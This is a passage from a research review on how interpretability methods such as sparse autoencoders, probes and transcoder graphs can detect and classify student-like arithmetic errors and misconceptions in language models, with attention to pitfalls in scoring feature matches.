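A researcher who asks a model to make a particular error knows which error to expect, but the model may fail to make it. In *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor*, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 four-option questions, described a misconception for each, and told it to answer as a student who had that misconception. When GPT-4 explained its choice, it picked the option predicted by the misconception in 61.7 percent of cases, though it could answer the same questions correctly 94.8 percent of the time. Showing it examples of other misconceptions made it worse at answering as the student would.

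The open models that Chen and colleagues tested also struggled to apply a malrule described in words. But Ross and Andreas trained models on the errors their method generates, which made the models better at simulating a given misconception.

A feature that is active on prompted errors may be responding to the description of the error or to the instruction to act as a student. Researchers can rule out the effect of the instruction by comparing prompts that ask for different malrules, and reduce the effect of the description by demonstrating a malrule without naming it. If the feature still predicts the wrong answers that the malrule produces on new problems, it carries information that the model could use to apply the malrule. The feature may still be irrelevant when the model makes a mistake it wasn't prompted to make.

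### Trained-in errors

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues used equations from MalAlgoLib to train misconceptions into three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They first trained each model to solve at least 90 percent of the equations correctly, then trained it on 100 to 3,200 solutions containing a single misconception.

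The models learned the misconception but applied it too widely. As they got better at reproducing it, they also got worse at types of equation where it could not arise. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely solved this for most misconceptions, even with one correct solution for every four that showed the misconception. For the misconception that turns 3(2x + 3) into 2x + 9, the model still made the intended error at least 90 percent of the time.

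Training on ten misconceptions together did not have this side effect. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the misconceptions, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent. With 80 examples of each, only one misconception in ten passed 90 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model distinguish right from wrong reasoning.

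Four of the ten misconceptions affect the last step in solving any equation, and on 6x = 18 they give x = 24, x = 18, x = −12 and x = 1/3. A model can produce all four on demand only if something in the prompt indicates which one to use, so a feature that separates them might represent only that cue.

When the training examples gave only the final wrong answer, without written steps, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30 percent of the time, even after 1,600 examples of a single one. For three misconceptions, including the one that gives 2x + 9, the figure was below 1 percent. The models trained on written steps therefore learned to write a particular wrong line, and a feature behind that error should matter most just before the line. The feature may have little in common with whatever causes a model to carry wrongly when it adds without writing out steps.

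Errors that a model has been trained to make are most useful for checking interpretability methods. If a method cannot find a feature for a malrule that a model reliably follows, its failure to find one for natural errors is little evidence that none exists. Finding a feature does not show that models without this training have it, because the training may have created it. Researchers can check for the same feature in the model before this training. They should also label each example by what the trained model wrote, since it may apply the malrule where it does not belong.

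### Borrowing a taxonomy from aphasia

Research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, has tested more directly whether a taxonomy of human errors applies to a model. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026) compares how 88 patients and LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that can describe images, named the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test. LLaVA makes few naming errors when intact, so the researchers added random noise to its weights to produce more. They sorted the responses into eight clinical categories and tested whether the same pictures tended to produce each category in patients and in the model.

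The predictions were based on LLaVA's design. The model chooses among words by meaning and context but has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. It should therefore match patients on errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not on errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat". Six error categories matched, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two that did not were real words that sound like the target (0.11) and invented words unlike the target (0.08).

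The match is less close than "six of eight" suggests. One of the six categories is correct answers, and the others may match partly because some pictures are hard for patients and models alike. Invented words that do sound like the target also matched, at 0.35, although the category is defined by sound and the researchers made no firm prediction about it. They think patients and the model make these errors on the same pictures for different reasons. Excluding failures to respond, the most common type of error on a picture was never the same for patients and the model.

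A similar study of arithmetic would compare students and models problem by problem, because two groups can make an error equally often but on different problems. Researchers would also specify in advance which malrules they expect a model to share. Students forget to clear a carry while working through columns from right to left, so a model that writes the answer directly should not make this error. Taking the square root of each term in a sum separately depends only on the form of the expression, so a model might make that error. Chen and colleagues found that models predict this square-root error well in students, but testing whether small models make it themselves would require a separate experiment.

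## Scoring the match between features and error types

A researcher with labelled solutions and a trained SAE must still decide what counts as a match between a feature and an error type. In the simplest case, one feature is active exactly when a solution contains a particular malrule. A score designed for that case can miss other kinds of match.

### Forms a match could take

A single feature for the malrule of borrowing without reducing the next column should be active on answers the malrule produces, such as 124 for 408 − 384, and inactive on correct answers and other errors. Several features could instead each cover part of the malrule. One might be active when the student fails to reduce the hundreds digit, and another when the student fails to reduce the tens digit. Each would rarely be active on solutions without the malrule but would miss many with it.

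An error could also involve an ordinary feature that is active at the wrong moment. Suppose a feature marks a carry into the current column. On 358 + 967 = 1325, it should be active at the hundreds column, because the tens column adds up to 12. On 328 + 967, the tens column adds up to only 9, but a student who never clears the carry adds 1 to the hundreds anyway and gets 1395. If the feature is active there too, it matches the procedure the student followed. The feature would look useless to a researcher who labelled whole solutions as right or wrong, because it is active in both. The researcher would see the match only by comparing the feature, column by column, with the carries the problem requires.

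The effect of a carry feature would depend on the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish "value-like" features, tied to fixed information such as a fact about Paris, from "pointer-like" features, tied to an operation on whatever the context supplies. They removed features from a 2-billion-parameter model in many contexts and found that pointer-like features mostly had scattered effects on the output. A carry feature would probably be pointer-like and favour no particular digit, since a carry turns a 4 into a 5 in one problem and an 8 into a 9 in another.

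In other errors, a feature that the correct procedure uses may stay inactive. A feature for reducing the next digit would be active in a correct solution to 408 − 384, where the 4 becomes 3, but inactive in the solution that gives 124. A search for features that are active on errors would miss this feature. The feature would also be inactive in the solution that gives 184, because a student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column never borrows. Its inactivity would therefore distinguish both malrules from the correct procedure, but not from each other.

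A malrule may also have no single matching feature. The SAE may spread the information over many features or fail to capture it, and in either case a probe trained on the whole hidden state would predict the malrule better than any one feature. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the malrule at that layer, at least in a form that a linear probe can detect.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

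Precision is the share of a feature's active cases that contain the error. Recall is the share of cases with the error on which the feature is active. In an invented example, a feature is active on 90 of 100 solutions with the smaller-from-larger malrule, 80 of 100 with the borrowing-without-reducing malrule, and 5 of 100 correct solutions. The example treats the feature as either on or off, so many pairs of solutions tie, and each tie counts as half in the AUROC.

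| Comparison | Precision | Precision of always answering "yes" | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, against correct solutions | 170/175 = 97% | 67% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Malrule A, against all other solutions | 90/175 = 51% | 33% | 90% | 0.74 |
| Malrule A, against malrule B | 90/170 = 53% | 50% | 90% | 0.55 |

The feature detects errors well but barely separates malrule A from malrule B. A researcher who had collected only correct solutions and solutions that follow malrule A would have found a precision of 95 percent and might have named the feature after malrule A.

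Precision also depends on how common each error is in the data. With only 10 solutions for malrule B, the feature would be active on about 8 of them, and its precision for A would rise to 90/103, or 87 percent, although the feature had not changed. The AUROC for A against B would stay at about 0.55. Real student errors are heavily skewed toward a few malrules, so a general error feature can look like a precise match for the most common one.

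The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). For malrule A against all other solutions, it is 0.65.

Researchers often rank thousands of features quickly by the difference between each feature's mean activation on cases with the label and its mean on cases without it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) choose features this way before training probes on them in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The ranking can favour features that are strongly active on only a few cases. Suppose there are 100 solutions with an error. One feature has an activation of 50 on 10 of them and zero on the rest, another has an activation of 4 on all 100, and both are at zero on correct solutions. The differences in means are 5 and 4, so the first feature ranks higher, although its AUROC is 0.55 and the second feature's is 1.0.

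### Automated scoring

A large SAE has too many features for people to read examples of each one, so researchers often have language models describe the features and score the descriptions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues follow a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One model reads up to 15 texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Another model reads the description and 100 texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

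The texts that do not activate the feature are chosen at random, and random text seldom contains subtraction. If a feature were active only on smaller-from-larger errors, the description "column subtraction" would score close to 1.0 despite being far too broad. If the inactive texts instead contained correct subtractions and errors from other malrules, the same description would score 0.5, because the model would predict that all 100 texts activate the feature.

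Feature descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a case closer to malrules, in which a feature that was strongly active on a passage explaining "borrowing" in subtraction turned out to respond to a fixed set of words, including "eggs" and "tax", whatever the context.

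With solutions generated by malrule programs, a researcher can skip the second model and compare the feature's activity with the program's labels directly.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face a similar problem with tests of traits such as anxiety, because they cannot observe the trait directly and check the score against it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers should judge such a test by whether its scores relate to other measurements as a theory of the trait predicts. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) but not too highly with measures of different things (discriminant validity).

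A malrule program can be used to judge a student's answers directly, but not what a feature represents, so a claim about a feature has to meet both requirements. The table below extends the invented example with malrules from the library by Chen and colleagues. It shows the percentage of solutions on which each feature is active, with 100 solutions per column. The solutions are to problems on which the subtraction malrules give different answers.

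| Feature | Smaller from larger | Borrow without reducing | Borrow from the bottom number | Add under a common root (√9 + √16 = √25) | Correct subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 5 |
| 2 | 88 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 42 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 2 | 97 |

Each row shows what a feature responds to. Feature 1 is active on errors of every kind, feature 2 on one malrule, and feature 5 on subtraction, whether or not the answer is correct.

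Each column shows which features respond to a malrule. For smaller-from-larger, feature 5 has the highest recall and feature 1 the second highest, so a researcher who read only that column could pick the wrong feature. For borrowing without reducing, features 3 and 4 each cover less than half of the solutions, but together they cover 87 percent if they are never active on the same solution. Borrowing from the bottom number has no feature of its own, because only the general error feature and the subtraction feature respond to it.

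Feature 2 has good discriminant validity in this table. To establish convergent validity, the researcher needs a second measure of the same malrule. Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, teachers and peers as examples of methods. For malrules, the methods could be SAE features and probes trained on different solutions. Feature 2 should correlate more strongly with a probe for smaller-from-larger than with SAE features for other malrules. If it correlates more strongly with the other SAE features, the features may all be responding to something the error types share, such as the layout of generated solutions.

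Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Searching thousands of features

The table has five features, but many SAEs have 16,384 or more. Testing 16,384 features against 20 error types gives 327,680 pairs. A pair passes the common threshold of p < 0.01 if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 1% of the time when the feature and error type are unrelated. Even if no feature were related to any error type, about 3,277 pairs would pass.

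When examples are scarce and many features are tested, the best one can score well by chance. Suppose all 16,384 features were independent random noise. With 100 solutions that contain an error and 100 that do not, the highest AUROC would typically be about 0.66. With 15 of each, it would be around 0.9. Most misconceptions in the Eedi data have fewer than 15 labelled options.

One remedy is to divide the 0.01 threshold by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.00000003. This keeps the chance of any false match below 1 percent, but it may also reject real matches if the data are limited. A researcher can instead split the data, use one half to choose the best feature for each error type, and test only those 20 pairs on the other half. At p < 0.01, chance would then produce 0.2 false matches on average. The held-out half should use different templates to rule out features that respond only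 to a template's layout.

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how much selecting features can change a result. They trained an SAE on 1,000 solutions that earned a high reward during a model's training and 1,000 that earned a low one. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the SAE's features separated the two groups. This score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 on the same solutions after they kept only the features that best separated the groups and projected them into a simpler space.

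When Nagilla and colleagues selected and projected features from an SAE trained on ordinary text, the score was only 0.02, so selection alone didn't produce the 0.79. They conclude that their own SAE had overfitted its training examples, mainly capturing whether a solution was complete. For example, 99 percent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 percent of the others. Held-out data from the same source would have exposed the overfitting but not the reliance on boxed answers, which would separate new solutions just as well. The study was small and used single runs.

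### Splitting and absorption

A search can only find features that the SAE has learned, and these may not match the categories in a catalogue of errors. As an SAE gets larger, a general feature often splits into more specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with no general feature left.

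In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using a task with unambiguous answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE, they found separate features for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". To detect splitting, they trained a probe on the best feature alone, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split when an added feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Features 3 and 4 in the invented table would easily pass this test. When "borrowing without reducing" is scored against all the other columns, feature 3 alone has an F1 score of 0.58, and the two features together reach 0.82 if they are never active on the same solution.

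Splitting is fairly harmless because the researcher can recombine the pieces. Chanin and colleagues identified a more troublesome problem, which they named feature absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". A feature specific to "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped slightly with the "starts with S" direction, and its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied about as much "starts with S" information as the general feature normally would. Removing the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but not if the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

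The penalty that keeps most features inactive causes absorption. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into its "short" feature and represent the word with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature became inactive whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

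Error types are nested in the same way, since every smaller-from-larger solution is also a wrong solution. If an SAE has a feature for this malrule, its general error feature may be inactive on those solutions. In the invented table, feature 1 might then be active on 3 percent of smaller-from-larger solutions instead of 90. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent these solutions as wrong. To check, the researcher can train a probe to detect errors in general and look for solutions where the probe detects an error but the general error feature is inactive. If another feature active on those solutions points partly in the probe's direction, absorption is the likely explanation.

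### Tests against known hierarchies

Larger SAEs may eventually recover the general features they lose. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with those most common in the training data. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE.

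Peng and colleagues also used three hierarchies with known structure: word prefixes, places and species. SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features did best at every level of all three. In some cases a general feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, as splitting would predict, but reappeared at even larger sizes. The theory requires an appropriate number of active features. It is also not yet clear whether the results extend to the hidden states of a model that generates text, where Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs.

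*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for a good hierarchy of features. One is that whenever a specific feature is active, its more general parent should be active too. The paper measures this as the share of cases activating the specific feature that also activate the parent. If feature 1 in the invented table were active on 80 of the 88 smaller-from-larger solutions that activate feature 2, the share on those solutions would be 0.91. Another requirement is that the two features' strengths should rise together, because a strong specific feature can weaken its parent without switching it off.

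Grandien and colleagues found that both forms of absorption damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on images. Their measures do not use a known hierarchy, so they test whether features are nested consistently but not whether the nesting is correct. An error catalogue could supply a known hierarchy if someone arranged its entries into levels, such as any error, any subtraction error, any borrowing error and a single malrule.

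### Different features from different training runs

An SAE's features also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights and paired up their features. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions (1 means identical directions, and 0 means perpendicular ones). Only 30 percent of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent between SAEs with about 33,000 features on a much smaller model.

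A feature that appears in only one run can still have a convincing description. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description received an automated score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75 percent of the time on average. However, their SAEs were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as SAEs grow. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction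 of the hidden state. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as parts of words.

The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the hidden-state space. A malrule that is rare in the SAE's training text could fall in such a region, so one run might produce a feature for it while the next divides the region differently. A researcher who finds a match should therefore repeat the search in several SAEs. If the feature disappears but a combination of features still predicts the malrule, the model contains the information and only the way the SAE divides it into features is arbitrary.

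### Random features and plain probes

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much standard scores depend on what an SAE has learned. They built baselines in which part of the SAE stays random. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction change but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

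| Test | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results don't show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the soft-frozen SAE, which came closest on descriptions and editing, can still learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, close to the 0.7 that counts as a match in the studies of training runs. The fully random versions did clearly worse, with editing scores of about 0.6.

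The result for predicting concepts is more worrying for a search over malrules. With only the single best feature for each concept, an SAE with random decoder directions reached 70 percent accuracy, the same as the trained SAE. One with a random encoder reached 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will correlate with any concept by chance. A researcher should therefore run the same search on a partly random SAE and give weight to a match only if the trained SAE does clearly better.

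Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71 percent of the data's variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. An SAE trained on general text is therefore unlikely to have a feature for a malrule that rarely appears in that text, even if the model represents the malrule.

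If the researcher already has labels, a probe is usually the better detector. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the hidden state, across 113 classification tasks. The SAE probes did better on 2.2 percent of the tasks. They gave no overall advantage when examples were few, one class was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong, all of which are common in data on misconceptions. They were also less robust to changes in the text. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translation.

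### SAEs as tools of discovery

Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable for studying a specific concept, since SAEs are better suited to exploration. This favours using a probe for a malrule already in the catalogue. A probe can find only what the researcher has labelled, so an SAE is more useful for wrong answers that don't match any entry.

Examining a feature can also reveal problems in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset of grammar judgments. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were mislabelled, and the researchers estimated from a majority vote of three language models that 25 percent of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature matched the corrected labels considerably better than logistic regression did. In another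 dataset, a feature that separated AI-written from human-written text was active mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a period. The researchers could have found both problems with logistic regression, but they noticed them first through SAE features.

The DEBUGGY project examined by hand only the errors that known bugs could not explain. A researcher could likewise take a model's wrong answers that no malrule predicts and group them by shared SAE features. They could then look for a common procedure within a group, write it as a program, and check whether it predicts the exact digits of wrong answers outside that group.

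## What hidden states reveal about errors so far

Few studies of errors in hidden states use labels as specific as a malrule. Most label answers only as right or wrong, because a program can often supply those labels. Fewer sort failures into types, and these are seldom the types an education researcher would choose.

### Reading the right digit and the wrong one

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers whose total was below 1,000. It got 3,329 of the 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1 percent. The researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of them with wrong answers, and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

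The probes predict only the hundreds digit, which the model writes first. This leaves out only one of the mistakes, since the hundreds digit was wrong in all the others. In later layers, the hidden states for different digits lie roughly in a circle. One probe therefore projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, with 36 degrees per digit, so 144 degrees means 4. It was right about 92 percent of the time in the last few layers, as good as a small neural network. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed.

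In the later layers, separate probes predicted the digit the model was about to write and the true digit, each with more than 90 percent accuracy. Half of the model's answers are wrong, so a probe that is 90 percent accurate on the true digit must identify it in at least 80 percent of the sums the model gets wrong. Most of the error detectors built on this information were also more than 90 percent accurate.

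A probe that finds the true digit might be doing the addition itself. To check, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these were 88 to 100 percent accurate. Probes at the same layer could not predict the sum, which they should have been able to do if they were adding, since both numbers were readable there. The check isn't conclusive, because later layers may hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add. The researchers favour the interpretation that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the true result and the probes refine it.

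Without further training, the detectors were also about 85 percent accurate on word problems when the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model could phrase its steps freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72 percent. The true digit was harder to read from the hidden states than the digit the model was about to write, with accuracy of at most 69 percent compared with 87 percent.

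These figures come from data in which about half the answers are wrong. On 10,000 ordinary sums, where about 104 answers would be wrong, a detector that is 95 percent accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch 99 of the errors. It would also flag about 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

The probes also could not distinguish one subtraction malrule from another, although they worked about as well when the researchers mixed subtraction problems with the sums. On 305 − 142, borrowing without reducing gives 263 and smaller-from-larger gives 243, instead of 163. A pair of hundreds-digit probes would return 2 and 1 for both errors, because the errors differ only in the tens digit, which the probes do not read.

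A LessWrong forum post, *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1*, describes a direction in DeepSeek R1 models that is active at the token where a mistake occurs. Changing the model's activity along this direction mostly affected whether it then wrote "Wait". The post argues that the direction is more general than this effect suggests, since models usually begin their corrections with that word. The project was preliminary, and its labels again distinguished only right from wrong.

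### Graphs of a reasoning step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect errors from how information moves through the model, rather than from a hidden state at one point, as a probe does. Working at Meta, they first trained a transcoder to imitate each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once. They then replaced the MLPs with the transcoders, so that the computation passes through features they can inspect.

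The researchers build an attribution graph for each step of a written solution. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the most likely next tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another. They trace these influences backward from the output and keep the nodes and edges that account for most of the total influence, for example 80 percent.

The graph becomes a list of numbers, including how many features are active in each layer, how strong and influential they are, how densely the nodes are connected, and how certain the model is of its next token. A classifier that combines many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. It does not use the meaning of any individual feature.

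Zhao and colleagues tested arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), and word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers trained on each task and tested on all three.

| Training data | Arithmetic | Boolean | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Boolean | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Word problems | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
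| All three | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Best alternative method | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The arithmetic result is strong, but errors made up only 1.2 percent of the arithmetic steps. To catch 95 percent of them, the classifier would also have to flag 37 percent of the correct steps, or about 32 false alarms for each error caught. Only 0.2 percent of the Boolean steps were wrong, so the Boolean result is based on only about 50 errors in the fifth of the data set aside for testing.

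Ordinary probes scored only 0.54 on arithmetic, which is surprising given the results for Gemma. The two studies used different models and tasks. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over a whole step and trained on data with very few errors, whereas the Gemma probes used the hidden state at the equals sign and were trained on balanced data. The advantage of graphs over probes might shrink if the probes used the hidden state at the most informative token.

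On the Boolean and word problems, one of these probes worked best on the embedding layer, where a hidden state reflects only the token itself. The average of these states over a step is little more than a record of which words the step contains. This probe scored 0.53 and 0.56, so word choice probably doesn't explain the graph classifier's success. The study did not include a stronger text baseline, which would also use the problem and the earlier steps.

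The main results use graphs from the last token of a completed step, when any error is already in the text. With graphs from the end of the previous step, the AUROC fell to 0.86 for arithmetic and 0.69 for Boolean expressions, and stayed at 0.70 for word problems. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the error, although some of it may reflect how hard the next step is.

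### Why a task is not an error type

The classifiers transfer poorly between tasks. One trained on Boolean expressions does worse than chance on word problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks produce distinct patterns of computation. That may be true, but the same result could occur if the errors were alike and only the tasks differed.

Suppose a correct arithmetic step has about 250 active features and a wrong one has about 300, while correct and wrong Boolean steps have about 400 and 450. An error adds 50 features in both tasks. A classifier built from decision trees might learn from arithmetic that any step with more than 275 features is probably wrong. It would then give every Boolean step the same high score, so its AUROC on Boolean steps would be 0.5.

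The two tasks can contain the same kind of mistake. In one of the study's examples, the model has to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It adds 5 and 9 correctly, but multiplies the sum by 7 before adding the other 7, and gets 105 instead of 147. In another, it has to evaluate an expression that reduces to "not (False or True)", which is false, but it applies "not" only to "False" and gets true. Both errors ignore the outer brackets, but the study labels them only as incorrect steps in separate datasets.

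The label "incorrect" also groups different kinds of mistakes within a task. Multiplying too early and writing 7 × 21 = 137 are both arithmetic errors, but only the first involves the order of operations. To show that graphs differ by error type, a researcher would need to separate these two errors within arithmetic, ideally on the same expressions. Zhao and colleagues corrected a premature multiplication in one example by setting a single transcoder feature for multiplication to zero, but one example isn't enough to establish a category of error.

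### Failures a model could have recovered from

A model can fail on a long solution because the problem is too hard for it, or because it makes a mistake it would not repeat on another attempt. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected solutions to 35,854 hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, taking 144,000 solutions from each model.

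They divided each wrong solution into steps and had the model generate new continuations from many of them, usually eight per step. They estimated the chance of recovery from each of these points as the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. A point counts as recoverable if this share is above 0.1 there or at any later point tested. The table shows how invented success rates at five points would be classified, and roughly what share of the larger model's wrong solutions falls in each group.

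| Share of continuations that succeed | Type of failure | Share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Problem beyond the model | 53% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0, 0 | Single fatal step | 38% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.375, 0.5 | Near miss | 9% |

In the second row, the fatal step comes between the third and fourth points. The drop to 0.25 is not fatal because the rate later rises.

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A text baseline that used eleven properties of the written solution, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The team had decided in advance that a probe must beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, so this probe did not qualify. Most of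 its apparent success was available from the text alone, but the hidden states did add some information, since combining the probe's score with the text properties raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04.

The probe also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. For the larger model, it rated the solution more likely right than wrong in 80 percent of the cases beyond the model and 81 percent of those with a fatal step, but only 47 percent of the near misses. The model's hidden states may therefore contain stronger signs of error in near misses than in solutions with a fatal step.

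A second probe on the same hidden states gave the opposite result. The researchers trained it on the success rates of the continuations for wrong solutions, instead of only the final result. For the larger model, the first probe scored a random solution with a fatal step above a random near miss 76 percent of the time, while the second did so only 40 percent of the time. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the training target caused the reversal. Near misses still have successful continuations near the end, so a probe that learns to predict success rates should score them higher. The two probes also differed in other ways, including which steps they could read together, so the study does not isolate the cause.

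If two probes can rank the same failures in opposite orders, neither order alone shows how the model organises errors. Probes could also disagree about malrules. A probe that learned how wrong an answer is might place borrowing errors near one another, while a probe that learned which column went wrong might separate them.

### Transcoder features and the location of the fatal step

Subhnil and colleagues also used transcoder features to separate problems beyond the model's ability from problems with a fatal step. For one wrong solution to each problem, they added up each feature's activation over the whole text and recorded whether the total was unusually high for that feature. They then gave a compressed version of these records to a simple classifier.

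| Model | Transcoder features | Hidden states | Best baseline without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The gain over the best baseline was 0.055 for the larger model, just above the required margin, and 0.049 for the smaller one, just below it. The classifier did better with transcoder features than with hidden states, but this may not be because the features are interpretable. The transcoders gave the classifier 40 to 64 times as many numbers, and the researchers did not try a random encoding of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines for SAEs show why that comparison matters.

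Some labels were also wrong because the grading program had marked correct answers as incorrect. When the researchers removed the doubtful cases, the classifier's gain over the baselines rose to 0.065 and 0.083. The classifier scored lower on the remaining problems, but the baselines' scores fell more.

Probes did not help locate the fatal step. For the smaller model, a probe with access to the complete solution came within two steps of it 46 percent of the time. A rule that always picked the same relative position, using only the solution's length, did so 47 percent of the time. The rule does well even though it uses no information about the mistake, because fatal steps tend to come late, with a median position about 70 percent of the way through. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup but gave no clear gain under the other.

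The hidden states might still contain the location. For about half of the solutions, the researchers had accidentally read the final step's hidden state at a position in an earlier step. They also estimated the fatal steps from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point tested, so the labels are noisy.

### Recoverability and the mistake itself

Subhnil and colleagues define a fatal step entirely by what the model does next, so a different model might recover from the same text. A fatal step is therefore not a specific type of mistake, and could contain a sign error, a misread condition or a poor choice of method. A step can also be wrong without being fatal, if the model usually notices and corrects it.

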